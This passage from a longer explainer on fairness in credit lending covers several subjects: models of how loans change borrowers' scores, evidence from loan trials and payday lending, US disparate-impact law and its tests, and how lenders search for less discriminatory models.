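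Valdrighi and colleagues tested their theory on the 2003 credit scores, with fairness weights from 0 (profit alone) to 1 (fairness alone). When repayment added 37.5 points to a score, every Rawlsian policy with a weight below about 0.09 did worse than a fairer one. That cutoff rose to about 0.19 when repayment added 75 points and 0.27 when it added 150, so lenders had more reason to be generous when repaying a loan helped the borrower more.

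These results leave out the lender's first-round losses, which can take time to recover. In the three-round example, the generous lender lost 1,500 in the first round, recovered 525 of it in the second, and came out ahead only after the third.

A lender can become more accurate by harming its applicants, as in the extreme case that Valdrighi and colleagues tested. For example, if applicants have a 50% chance of repaying, the lender is wrong half the time whether it approves or refuses them. If it approves them, the chance of repaying a later loan might fall to 30% for those who default. Refusing those people next time would be wrong only 30% of the time. A lender that counted only profits and losses on its loans would gain nothing by refusing them, so profit is a safer measure here than accuracy.

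### How far refused applicants have to go

None of these criteria measures how hard it is for refused applicants to qualify later. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* gives the example of two refused applicants, one who needs $200 more income to qualify and one who needs $400 more. If the second kind of applicant is more common in one group, that group's refused applicants will find it harder to qualify, even when approval rates are equal.

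The paper defines effort as the smallest weighted change that would bring an applicant up to the threshold. The weights reflect how hard each feature is to change, and features such as the purpose of the loan count as fixed. One version treats each change separately, while another accounts for how changing one feature affects others, as when a higher income lowers the debt-to-income ratio.

The researchers tested this on 9,195 US mortgages from 2018. Women and men repaid at almost the same rate (93.1% and 93.2%) and had nearly identical average credit scores. When a model approved both groups at the same rate, the women it refused tended to be further from approval than the men it refused. The size of the difference is uncertain because it varied widely across the five test runs. The data contain only loans that lenders had made, so the "refused" applicants are borrowers whom the researchers'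 model would have turned down.

Adding a penalty for unequal effort cut the gap by about 60% at the largest weight tested, with little loss of accuracy. Interest revenue fell, and the paper suggests the model may have tightened its standards for marginal applicants, which would be another form of levelling down. The version with knock-on effects cut the gap by more than 90%, but predicted default less accurately and raised the lender's expected losses.

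The same method can be used to show refused applicants what to change. For a person with a credit score of 662 and an income of $92,000, one suggested plan was to raise the score by 14 points, earn $7,000 more, borrow slightly less, reduce the debt ratio a little and find a co-borrower. This is more specific than a list of reasons for refusal, though some people may be unable to find a co-borrower. The study did not test whether applicants follow such plans, or whether those who do become more likely to repay.

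### What a marginal loan does to real borrowers

To measure a loan's effect, researchers need to compare people who are alike except that chance, or a few points on a score, led to some being approved and others refused. They cannot simply compare borrowers with refused applicants, because lenders choose the safer applicants.

*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports the South African trial that J-PAL describes. A lender charging about 200% annual interest had narrowly rejected 787 loan applicants, and it gave a randomly chosen part of the group a second chance. Six to twelve months later, those people were about 11 percentage points more likely than the others to have a job, and fewer of them had gone hungry, but they also reported more stress. This supports the leg-up effect, at least for applicants close to the threshold.

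Approval cut-offs allow a similar comparison without an experiment, because applicants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike. Fringuellotti's study of business loans used this approach and found that approval raised incomes.

Payday loans, which are small and usually fall due on the borrower's next payday, show the opposite effect. Skiba and Tobacman (2019), in *Do Payday Loans Cause Bankruptcy?*, compared first-time applicants on either side of a US lender's cut-off. The typical loan was about $300, but approval roughly doubled the rate of personal bankruptcy. Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2019), in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, used the same design in the UK and found that the loans brought brief relief, followed by a lasting rise in defaults and in breaches of overdraft limits.

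The repayment schedule might explain the difference, since the South African borrowers typically had about four months to repay, while payday borrowers often take out one loan after another. High interest rates do not explain it, because the South African loans were expensive too. Whatever the reason, a simulation that gives every loan the same effect will be wrong about some lenders.

### Does a better score make a better borrower?

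The simulations usually assume that a higher score means a higher chance of repaying. When a credit bureau deletes an old bankruptcy from someone's file, the score jumps although nothing else about the person has changed that day, so researchers can test whether the score itself has an effect.

Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, found that US consumers got higher scores and more credit cards after old records were deleted from their credit reports. Later, their scores fell and they became more likely to default. Raising a score therefore does not by itself make someone a safer borrower. A lender learns more from a rise in score caused by repayment than from one caused by an expired record. But the simulations depend on a stronger claim, that repayment improves a borrower's future chances rather than only revealing what those chances already were.

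Evidence on whether bad credit records hurt people's job prospects is mixed. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) compared Americans whose bankruptcy records were deleted after seven years with others whose records lasted ten. Earlier deletion raised credit scores and borrowing but had no detectable effect on employment or earnings. *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2018) found that in Sweden, an extra year with a bad mark reduced employment by 3 percentage points and annual wages by about $1,000. If the Swedish result applies elsewhere, a default can make the next loan harder to repay, as the feedback models assume.

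### Do the assumed numbers hold up?

Neither the South African trial nor the trial of credit-building loans found an average effect on scores. The usual assumption is that borrowers gain 75 points for repaying and lose 150 for defaulting. Under that rule, someone with a 70% chance of repaying should gain only 7.5 points on average, so the model predicts an average change near zero for marginal borrowers. These trials therefore neither confirm nor refute the 75-point reward.

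The assumption that refusal is harmless is reasonable for its direct effect on credit scores, but refusal can help or harm people in other ways. Refused applicants in South Africa were less likely to have a job than those given a second chance at a loan. In the US, people refused a payday loan were less likely to go bankrupt than those who were approved.

None of these studies set out to measure whether repeated refusals make a whole group less willing to apply. This reluctance causes the applicant pool to shrink in the 2019 retention model and accounts for much of the wealth gap in Palit and colleagues' simulation, so both results depend on an effect whose size is still a guess.

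## What does disparate-impact law ask of a lender, and do the fairness criteria meet it?

US regulators and courts were comparing how lenders treat different groups long before computer scientists proposed equal opportunity or equalised odds. They use two doctrines: disparate impact, which concerns neutral practices with unequal effects, and disparate treatment, which means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Some ways of meeting a fairness criterion make a disparate-impact claim less likely but a disparate-treatment claim more likely.

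A lender that waives its minimum income for a white applicant but enforces it against a Black applicant with an identical file is engaging in disparate treatment. This example closely follows one in the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, which states that such treatment is illegal whether or not the lender consciously intended to discriminate.

Suppose a lender refuses every mortgage below $100,000 because small loans cost almost as much to process as large ones and earn less. The rule applies to everyone, but if Black applicants tend to buy cheaper homes, it excludes a larger share of them. This could be disparate impact, depending on how good the lender's reason is and whether another rule would serve the same purpose as well.

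### From a power plant to credit scores

Disparate-impact doctrine began in employment law with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power required workers at a generating plant to have a high school diploma or pass intelligence tests to be hired or move to better jobs. The company had not designed these requirements to measure ability to do any particular job, and they kept out many Black workers. The Court ruled that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer can show a business necessity. It also said that the Act does not guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications (reprinted in Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*).

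Congress passed ECOA three years later. The Act at first covered only sex and marital status, and Congress added race, age and other grounds in 1976. A Senate report on those amendments said that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives, with *Griggs* as a guide. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original Regulation B, relied on this legislative history when it added an "effects test" in a 1977 footnote. This account comes from the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that removed the effects test. ECOA does not mention the test, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact.

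The doctrine has a firmer basis for mortgages, because the Fair Housing Act of 1968 also applies to them. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc* (2015). A non-profit complained that a Texas agency was keeping Dallas segregated through its choice of which low-income housing to support with tax credits. The agency had approved credits for 49.7% of the homes proposed in areas with very few white residents, but only 37.4% in areas where nearly everyone was white. (Both figures exclude housing for the elderly.)

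The Court held, five to four, that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the majority read this phrase as describing a result rather than a motive. The Court did not decide whether the Texas agency had broken the law.

### What counts as causing a gap?

The 2015 ruling also limited the doctrine by requiring a plaintiff who relies on a statistical gap to identify a policy that caused it, a requirement the Court called "robust causality". This protects defendants from liability for disparities they did not create. For example, the claim against the Texas agency should fail if federal rules left it little choice about where the credits went.

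How this applies to credit scores is not obvious. The lender in the two-group example could argue that it did not create the financial differences behind A's lower scores, but Duke Power lost even though it had not created the differences in schooling behind its diploma rule. A more workable reading is that a lender is responsible for the effects of its own rule, given those differences. Here, the threshold leads to 700 refusals in A and 300 in B, and a different rule would have led to different numbers.

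Some courts are much stricter. In 2019, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the dismissal of a complaint against landlords who refused tenants with housing vouchers. The complaint did not allege enough facts to show robust causation, according to Justia's *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co* (2019). Under the court's test, according to the Pro Bono Desk Manual's *Discriminatory Effect*, the person suing must show either that a change in how the defendant enforced a policy caused the disparity, or that the policy made the minority group the dominant group among those affected.

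Taken literally, the dominant-group test depends on the minority's share of applicants. When A and B are the same size, A makes up 70% of the applicants the lender refuses. If A were a tenth of all applicants, with each group's approval rate unchanged, it would make up only about 21% of those refused. Morris-Sammons (2025), in *Pleading for Housing Justice*, objects more generally that the causation requirement has led courts to ignore the history of segregation.

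The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has been more lenient toward plaintiffs. Emigrant Mortgage Company, which lost there, complained in its *Supplemental Brief for Petitioners* (2025) that the court had called the robust-causality language "non-binding".

### The three steps

In 2013, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development set out a three-step test, which the Supreme Court described in its 2015 ruling. The effects test in Regulation B worked in much the same way.

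| Step | Who has to prove it | What they have to prove | In the two-group example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | The person suing | A particular practice causes a disproportionate burden | The threshold of 0.8 approves 30% of A and 70% of B |
| Justification | The lender | The practice is necessary for a legitimate interest | Loans below the threshold lose money on average |
| Alternative | The person suing | Another practice would serve that interest with a smaller gap | Perhaps a score that includes rent payments |

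It matters a great deal who has to prove whether an alternative exists. In the Texas case, the trial court required the agency to prove that there was none, and the appeals court reversed the decision for that reason. A lender would find it hard to rule out every possible model, but an applicant who sues has to find a better one, usually without having built a credit model or seen the lender's data.

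The test also does not specify how much profit a lender must give up. The old commentary to Regulation B, reprinted in the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, protected a practice if it met a legitimate need that the lender could not reasonably meet "as well" by means with less disparate impact. This suggests that an alternative must perform about as well as the existing practice. The housing regulation required only that the alternative could serve the lender's interest, which might allow some loss of profit.

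### The adverse impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The simplest evidence of a disproportionate effect is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the most favoured group's. In the example, it is 30% / 70%, or 0.43.

Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) is evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from hiring, where federal agencies adopted it in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Even for employers, it does not define discrimination, because the guidelines say that a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact and that a larger one may not if the sample is very small. Kumar and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has given no official guidance on how to measure a disparity under ECOA.

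The ratio depends heavily on how many people the lender approves overall. In the example, the ratio would be 0.25 if the lender approved only the top band and 0.67 if it approved the top three.

When lenders approve most applicants, even a large difference in denial rates can pass the four-fifths rule. In 2024, lenders denied 27.2% of Black applicants and 12.1% of white applicants for home-purchase mortgages. If everyone not denied counts as approved, the Black approval rate was 83% of the white rate, which is above four-fifths even though lenders denied Black applicants more than twice as often.

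Kumar and colleagues mention another measure with some precedent in credit, the standardised mean difference. When applied to scores, it does not depend on the lender's threshold. In the example, the average score is 0.635 in A and 0.815 in B, and scores within a group have a standard deviation of about 0.19, so the group averages are 0.96 standard deviations apart.

### How closely do the criteria match the law?

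No step of the disparate-impact test requires equal error rates, or even equal approval rates. A gap in approval rates starts the inquiry, so a lender that meets demographic parity will rarely face an inquiry. But a lender with a large gap can still win by justifying it.

A lender's obvious justification for a score is that it predicts repayment accurately. The Supreme Court lets employers keep a requirement that reasonably measures job performance, and a lender can argue the same for a score that measures the risk of default. According to Kumar and colleagues, no disparate-impact challenge to credit scores had succeeded as of 2022. They point to official guidance that was generous about what counts as a business necessity, and to lenders' credible argument that scoring gives minority applicants more credit than other methods do.

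The Federal Reserve's 2007 report to Congress found that credit scores have a "differential effect" but no disparate impact, because the characteristics behind them do not act as stand-ins for race. The report counts a characteristic as a stand-in if it stops predicting repayment once the analyst controls for race or looks at one racial group alone. The score in the two-group example would pass this test, since it predicts repayment equally well within A and within B. But the test is narrower than the legal one, because a practice can burden a group without standing in for race.

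The law is stricter than calibration in one respect. Corbett-Davies and Goel's bank, which excludes Black applicants by scoring zip codes alone, has calibrated scores but would fail at the third step, because a fuller score would earn more and refuse fewer creditworthy Black applicants. (Its intent would also make this disparate treatment.)

Kumar and colleagues consider equal opportunity the closest match to existing case law on credit. Higher courts generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants rather than all applicants, and equal opportunity compares applicants who would repay. By this measure, the ratio in the example is 41.7% / 77.9%, or 0.54.

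But a court could also define a qualified applicant as someone with a score of at least 0.8. The lender approved every such applicant in both groups, so the ratio becomes 1. The CFPB has used a similar comparison, estimating how much group membership changes the chance of denial when other credit characteristics are equal. In the example that change is zero, because everyone in a score band gets the same decision. A court that uses the lender's own score to decide who is qualified in effect accepts the lender's justification before the lender has had to prove it.

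The repayment definition avoids this problem but is hard to use in court, because nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid.

A gap in true positive rates could help a plaintiff in two other ways. It might cast doubt on the lender's justification if it arises because the score predicts repayment poorly in one group. To show this, the plaintiff would also need to compare the score's accuracy in each group, because an accurate score can produce a gap too. The gap could also help in choosing between two models that earn the lender about the same.

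Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, a requirement with no real counterpart in the three steps. As Kumar and colleagues point out, discrimination law focuses much more on refusing qualified people than on approving unqualified ones.

The table compares several rules for the lender in the example. In the row on rent data, the lender collects rent records from everyone and uses them to split the third band into halves with repayment chances of 90% and 50%. It then approves the safer half in both groups.

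| Rule | Adverse impact ratio | Gap in true positive rates | Profit | Same rule for both groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.8 | 0.43 | 36 points | 5,000 | Yes |
| One threshold, third band approved | 0.67 | 20 points | 2,500 | Yes |
| One threshold at 0.8, with rent data | 0.56 | 26 points | 6,250 | Yes |
| Equal opportunity, cheapest version | 0.86 | None | 4,028 | No |
| Equalised odds | 0.84 | None | 3,938 | No |
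| Demographic parity | 1.00 | 6 points in A's favour | 3,750 | No |

Rent data would be a strong candidate for a less discriminatory alternative, as long as collecting it cost less than the extra profit of 1,250. The resulting ratio of 0.56 would still be below four-fifths, but the lender could defend the remaining gap as the result of a better prediction. Approving the whole third band would halve the lender's profit, so a court would be unlikely to require it. (Lenders have several ways of looking for such alternatives, which the next section describes.)

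Equal opportunity and equalised odds also pass the four-fifths rule here, but not in general. Chhun and colleagues describe a lender with perfect foresight that approves 50 of 100 people in one group and 80 of 100 in the other. This lender meets both criteria, yet its adverse impact ratio is only 0.63.

### Are separate thresholds legal?

The larger legal problem, shown in the last column of the table, is that equal opportunity usually requires a separate threshold for each group, so two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because of their race.

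Under the cheapest version of equal opportunity, an applicant in B with an 85% chance of repaying could say that the lender would have approved them if they were in A. The CFPB's commentary makes this hard to defend. A credit score may not use any protected characteristic except age, and a lender may not relax its standards for one racial group but not for similar applicants from another. Wanting to be fair is no defence, because disparate treatment does not require a conscious intent to discriminate.

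A court that found disparate impact would also be unlikely to order separate thresholds. The Supreme Court said in 2015 that remedies should concentrate on removing the offending practice, and that courts should try to make any further measures race-neutral. It warned that racial targets or quotas could raise difficult constitutional questions. In the Texas case, the trial court had set no racial target but had ordered the agency to give extra points to homes near good schools and to rule out sites next to hazards such as landfills. The equivalent for a lender would be to change what goes into the score for every applicant.

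Age is an exception because any lender may favour applicants aged 62 or over, and so could lower their threshold to close a gap in true positive rates. A lender may also use one scorecard for applicants under 30 and another for everyone else. Lenders may therefore have legal ways to meet equal opportunity between older and younger adults that they don't have between racial groups.

Special purpose credit programmes are another exception. ECOA lets lenders set these up for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit, and lenders could once select participants by race or sex. In effect, a lender could lower the threshold for A without raising it for B. According to NCLC, the 2026 rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to select participants.

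A lender might try to avoid the problem by using a criterion other than race. Meursault and colleagues, for example, lowered the threshold in poorer neighbourhoods, and neighbourhood income is not a protected characteristic. But the current commentary also prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies for a protected characteristic, if the lender designs or applies them with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. A lender that lowered the threshold to reach poorer customers would have a reasonable defence, but one that did so to approve more Black applicants might not.

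### Using race to train a model but not to make decisions

Some fairness methods use race only during training. The developer penalises the model for gaps between groups, and the finished model scores each applicant without using their race as an input. Scholars disagree about whether this is lawful and whether it is better than using race openly.

The law professor Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that taking race into account when building a model is not always discrimination. Developers make many choices, such as which data to collect and which outcome to predict, and they can check how each choice affects different groups without treating any individual worse because of race. The Supreme Court's 2015 ruling gives this view some support, since the Court said that awareness of race does not by itself invalidate an effort to solve a problem by race-neutral means. In the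 example, the lender might start collecting rent data because it noticed how many creditworthy people it was refusing in A, but it would still score everyone in the same way.

Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018) are more sceptical in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* They show that a model trained in this way can treat the groups differently through other features that are correlated with group membership. Suppose that 90% of A and 10% of B speak a certain language at home. A model penalised for refusing too many people in A might learn to add points for speaking it. This would work roughly like a lower threshold for A, except that it would miss the tenth of A who do not speak the language and help the tenth of B who do. Lipton and colleagues conclude that if different treatment is the aim, it is better to do it openly.

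The objection is persuasive for a model that rewards a proxy, but much less so for one that uses better information. It is also of little use to a US lender, which may not use race openly in a credit score. The current rule on proxies makes a model that rewards a proxy risky too, because the lender's records would show that it trained the model to help a particular group.

### Does the law consider harm that comes later?

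Liu and colleagues judge a lending rule by how borrowers' credit scores change after the loan. Neither legal doctrine includes this calculation. However, ECOA covers every aspect of a credit transaction, including, according to the commentary, how a lender treats borrowers who fall behind. A borrower can therefore sue over a harmful loan as well as a refusal.

Lawyers call one version of this reverse redlining, which ABA Banking Journal (2026) defines as offering credit on unfair terms because of a person's race and geographic area. Eight Black homeowners in New York City sued a mortgage lender in *Saint-Jean v. Emigrant Mortgage Company*, which the Second Circuit decided in 2025. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *2nd Circuit affirms reverse redlining verdict against a lending institution* (2025), the homeowners said that Emigrant sought out Black and Latino people in poor neighbourhoods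 who had a lot of home equity, offered them refinancing loans that charged exorbitant interest after a default, and foreclosed when they defaulted.

A jury sided with the homeowners. At a second trial on damages in 2016, four of them won a total of $722,044 and the other four won $1 each, according to National Mortgage News' *Supreme Court rejects Emigrant's reverse redlining appeal*. The Second Circuit upheld the result 2–1. The dissenting judge objected, among other things, to how the trial judge had explained disparate impact to the jury. The Supreme Court declined to review the case.

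The lender's alleged strategy shows how one of Liu and colleagues' results can fail. In their model, a profit-maximising lender does no active harm as long as a default is relatively worse for the lender than for the borrower. Valuable collateral can make default relatively worse for the borrower instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender earns 10 on a repaid loan and 5 on a default, because selling the house covers both the debt and the extra interest. It then profits whatever the chance of repayment, so it has no reason to refuse anyone, while the borrower may lose their home. The homeowners' own lawyers describe a massive loss of home equity in Relman Colfax's *January 2026 Newsletter* (2026).

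The homeowners also had to show they had not sued too late, because the harm took time to appear. They sued in 2011 and 2014, and the dissenting judge put the lender's last relevant act in 2008. The Texas Bankers Association's *Circuit Court Affirms Reverse Redlining Judgment* explains that the court treated the discriminatory targeting, rather than the unfavourable terms, as the injury. This matters because borrowers can read the terms when they sign, but may take years to discover whom else the lender has targeted.

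NCLC suggests looking for evidence of targeting in where a lender advertises and opens branches. Targeting claims remain possible under ECOA after the 2026 rule because they can rest on intent. The CFPB had supported the homeowners in court, arguing in *Saint-Jean et al. v. Emigrant Mortgage Co. & Emigrant Bank* that aiming harmful loans at particular groups or neighbourhoods on a prohibited basis violates the Act.

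Reverse redlining covers only part of the harm in Liu and colleagues' model. A lender that made too many ordinary loans to group A in order to meet demographic parity could lower the group's average credit score without targeting anyone or offering unfair terms, and it is unclear which legal doctrine would apply. The law also measures harm differently from the model, because damages compensate the particular borrowers who sued, while the model's outcome curve offsets one borrower's default against another's improved score.

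### Does disparate impact lead to quotas?

The main objection to the doctrine is that lenders will manage their numbers by race to avoid being sued. In 2015, the Supreme Court warned that without adequate safeguards, disparate-impact liability could lead organisations to adopt numerical quotas, and it gave this as a reason for requiring robust causality. The CFPB argued similarly in 2026 that liability might lead lenders to consider protected characteristics when designing policies, contrary to ECOA's purpose, or to avoid new policies that would expand credit.

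The four-fifths rule shows how this could happen. Suppose the lender in the example decides that it must reach a ratio of 0.8 as cheaply as possible. It would refuse everyone in B's second band and approve 20 more people from A's third band, which gives approval rates of 32% for A and 40% for B and a profit of 4,150. Three hundred people with an 85% chance of repaying would be denied loans because they belong to B. This is a quota and also disparate treatment. If the lender kept a single rule for everyone, it could reach 0.8 only by approving the top three bands and three-eighths of the bottom one, and would lose 1,250.

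The ratio can also discourage useful changes. A new model that raised approval rates from 30% to 32% in group A and from 70% to 80% in group B would help both groups but lower the ratio from 0.43 to 0.40.

But the law does not require a ratio of 0.8. A lender with a ratio of 0.43 can keep its threshold if it can justify that threshold and nobody identifies a suitable alternative. The Court observed that most federal appeals courts had allowed disparate-impact claims in housing for decades without dire consequences. Some commenters on the CFPB's proposal complained that it gave no examples of lenders changing their policies in the way the agency feared. Others argued that credit is not like college admissions, because approving one applicant does not require refusing another.

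That last argument is only partly right. The lender in the example is not forced to refuse anyone in B, but doing so is the cheapest way to raise the ratio. The better reply is that the lender does not have to raise the ratio. That reply depends on lenders trusting the courts to accept a good justification, and a cautious lender might prefer to avoid the lawsuit.

The mortgage figures give no sign that quotas were common. By the National Consumer Law Center's count, which differs slightly from the one used above, lenders refused Black applicants 1.8 times as often as white applicants in 2004 and 2.0 times as often in 2024, although disparate-impact claims were available throughout. Widespread quotas would probably have lowered that ratio. Individual lenders may still have made smaller adjustments.

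## How do lenders test their models and look for less discriminatory ones?

Applicants who sue rarely have the data to build a less discriminatory model, so most searches for one happen inside the lender, before anyone complains. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) gives the first empirical account of this work, based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. The interviews predate the 2026 federal rule and include nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators.

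### From variable review to a search

Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated fair-lending team. These teams first rate each model by how directly it affects customers, so models that approve or price loans get the most testing.

Staff then review the model's input variables to prevent disparate treatment. They ask whether each variable has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and test whether it correlates so strongly with race or another protected characteristic that it could act as a proxy. A former regulator said lenders often sort variables into green, yellow and red lists, and keep the red ones out of their models.

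The riskiest models also get a disparate-impact test. Lenders compare approval rates using the adverse impact ratio, and scores or interest rates using the standardised mean difference. Some also estimate how much group membership changes an applicant's chances. Lenders usually estimate race from names and addresses, a method many adopted after the CFPB described it publicly. The law covers many more characteristics, but one engineer said firms mostly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

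If the gap is large enough, many lenders look for an alternative model. Most interviewees described "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one variable, retrains the model, and repeats this for each of the others. For a model with 20 variables, this produces 20 alternatives out of more than a million possible combinations of variables. A few firms search much more widely, building thousands of models and picking the fairest one that performs within 1–2% of the original. At the other extreme, a lawyer said their firm often did no statistical testing of models built on ordinary credit data, partly because it was unsure what it would change.

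### The wall around race data

At many lenders, the people who build models never see applicants' race. A separate team holds that information and tests the models, to keep race out of them. One engineer said the drawback was that if a model failed, its builders were told to change it but could not see the analysis that showed what was wrong.

One lender gives its model developers a tool that reports a model's disparities without revealing anyone's race. The lender limits how often they can use it, because someone who tested 150 versions of a model could begin to work out people's race. Other firms now let the same team build the best-performing model and then test it for disparities.

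Fear of disparate-treatment claims also limits how lenders search. Many avoid methods that use race during training, although these tend to reduce gaps more effectively than dropping variables. Black and colleagues disagree that the law prohibits these methods. Some firms are comfortable using race only to choose among finished models. The two approaches differ less than they seem to, since a lender that picks the fairest of thousands of models has also used race to decide which model scores applicants.

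### Why less discriminatory models exist

Many models can predict about equally well but approve different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact therefore has a less discriminatory alternative, and that businesses should have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find one.

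In the two-group example, the lender refuses the third band, 300 people in A and 200 in B, because only 70% of them would repay. Suppose two new models can each pick out 200 people from this band who have a 90% chance of repaying. Model X uses length of credit history and picks 80 people in A and 120 in B. Model Y uses bank-account records and picks 140 in A and 60 in B. With either model, the lender approves the 200 people picked and, as before, everyone in the top two bands.

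| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in A and B | 380, 820 | 440, 760 |
| Borrowers who repay | 1,080 of 1,200 | 1,080 of 1,200 |
| Profit | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 38 points | 23 points |
| Gap in false positive rates | 30 points | 25 points |

Each model wrongly approves 120 people and wrongly refuses 370, but the people affected are different. A lender that built only Model X would have a wider gap than necessary and might never find out that a narrower one was possible. However, 60 fewer people in B get loans under Model Y than under Model X.

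Models can differ in this way even if they use the same data and method, because training usually involves some randomness. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Hays, Laufer and colleagues retrained standard models thousands of times on income, employment and mortgage data. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20% between the extremes, while accuracy almost always varied by less than 5%.

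### Ways to search

| Method | What the lender does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-one | Removes each variable in turn and retrains | Tries few alternatives, and other variables may carry the same information |
| Random retraining | Changes the random starting point or resamples the training data | Finds only models similar to the original |
| Wider search | Tries many combinations of variables and training settings | Takes more computing and can reward lucky results |
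| Exact optimisation | Calculates the smallest gap possible within set limits on errors | Practical mainly for simple models |
| Adversarial debiasing | Uses a second model to detect disparities and corrects the first during training | Uses group data in training, which many lenders consider legally risky |

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed an exact method. The user sets maximum false positive and false negative rates, which represent the needs of the business. Within those limits, the method finds the model with the smallest gap between groups, for example in false negative rates. If false negatives are wrongful refusals, closing the gap in false negative rates achieves equal opportunity.

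A lender can also search across different types of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes this approach and uses mortgage lending as its case study.

### Does a smaller gap last?

A search for less discriminatory models can find one that looks fair only by luck. Suppose a lender trains 100 models that would all produce a gap of 10 points among future applicants. In a limited test sample, chance typically shifts each measured gap by 2 points, independently of the others. The smallest measured gap would then be about 5 points on average. The lender would believe it had halved the gap, but the gap among new applicants would still be 10 points.

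In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested how serious this problem is. They trained models on one part of a dataset, chose the one with the smallest selection gap on a second part, and measured its gap on a third. On a large dataset used to predict whether people earn over $50,000, choosing among 100 models reduced the gap by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the method. Predictions improved slightly with one type of model but got worse with another.

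On the small German Credit dataset, the search produced no reliable reduction. It picked the model that turned out to be fairest at most about 2% of the time, compared with 1% for a random choice. The original gap was also very small, so there was little to reduce. A lender with few applicants from a particular group could face the same difficulty.

Judging models in hindsight creates a related problem in court. For example, a rule could approve everyone who repaid in the lender's old data and everyone who applied after the model went into use. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no approval gap on the new data, but would be useless for lending. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that good results on past data are not enough. Their definition of a less discriminatory alternative requires a reasonable expectation that it will be at least as accurate in future and have a significantly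 smaller gap. They also warn against penalising a lender for rejecting a model that later turned out to be fairer, since even an honest search will often reject such models.

### Can a lender prove that no better model exists?

For a simple model and a fixed dataset, exact optimisation can show that no model of that type has a smaller gap within the chosen limits. The proof does not cover other types of model, additional data or future applicants.

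Laufer and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, even if the lender knows the whole population. But they also showed that a lender with that knowledge could efficiently get very close to the smallest gap. If the law requires only significant improvements, computational difficulty is little excuse for missing one.

They also examined the defence that unequal base rates make an approval gap unavoidable. In the two-group example, a lender with perfect foresight would approve all 1,450 repayers and earn 14,500. It could equalise approval rates by refusing 180 repayers in B and still earn 12,700. The actual lender earns 5,000, so unequal base rates alone do not prevent it from earning as much with no gap. But the proof assumes a rule that can tell who will repay, and there may be no real model that can do that well enough. Using only the four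 score bands, a lender with equal approval rates can earn at most 3,750.

A lender also has to decide when to stop looking for a less discriminatory model. If models come from the same random training process, the 61st has a 1 in 61 chance of having a smaller measured gap than all 60 before it. Hays and colleagues combine a cautious estimate of this chance with a limit on how much the gap could shrink. The lender can stop once the likely improvement is worth less than the cost of training another model. It can then show a court or regulator the calculation, which holds at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%.

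In their experiments, the expected improvement from one more model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than 10. The computing for about four million models cost an estimated $165. But those models used samples of only 3,000 people. Real credit models may use millions of records, which makes each model more expensive and probably reduces the variation between them. The calculation of expected improvement also covers only the training process the lender chose, so it cannot show whether adding bank-account records would help.

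### How much accuracy should a lender give up?

When a team finds a fairer model that predicts slightly less well, business managers usually decide whether to use it. An executive can reject the model and accept the legal risk. Interviewees described frequent conflict over these decisions, and one called it "the source of half of my misery in life".

Some modellers reject almost any loss of predictive performance. A common measure of performance is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between the cumulative score distributions of repayers and defaulters. An interviewee said that some modellers would refuse an alternative with a statistic of 0.49 if the original model's was 0.50. Yet a lender may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, and the interviewee asked why the lender could not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

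*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three tolerances that recur in practice. A lender may accept a less discriminatory alternative that performs within one or two percentage points of the current model, one within the margin of error, or one that still outperforms an earlier version of its system.

How much a tolerance for lost profit helps depends on which models the search has found. If the lender in the original example could give up 2% of its profit, or 100, it could make 20 more loans in the third band. Choosing those borrowers by lot from both groups would raise the adverse impact ratio only from 0.43 to 0.44. Switching from Model X to Model Y raises the ratio from 0.46 to 0.58 and costs nothing.

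### The Upstart monitorship

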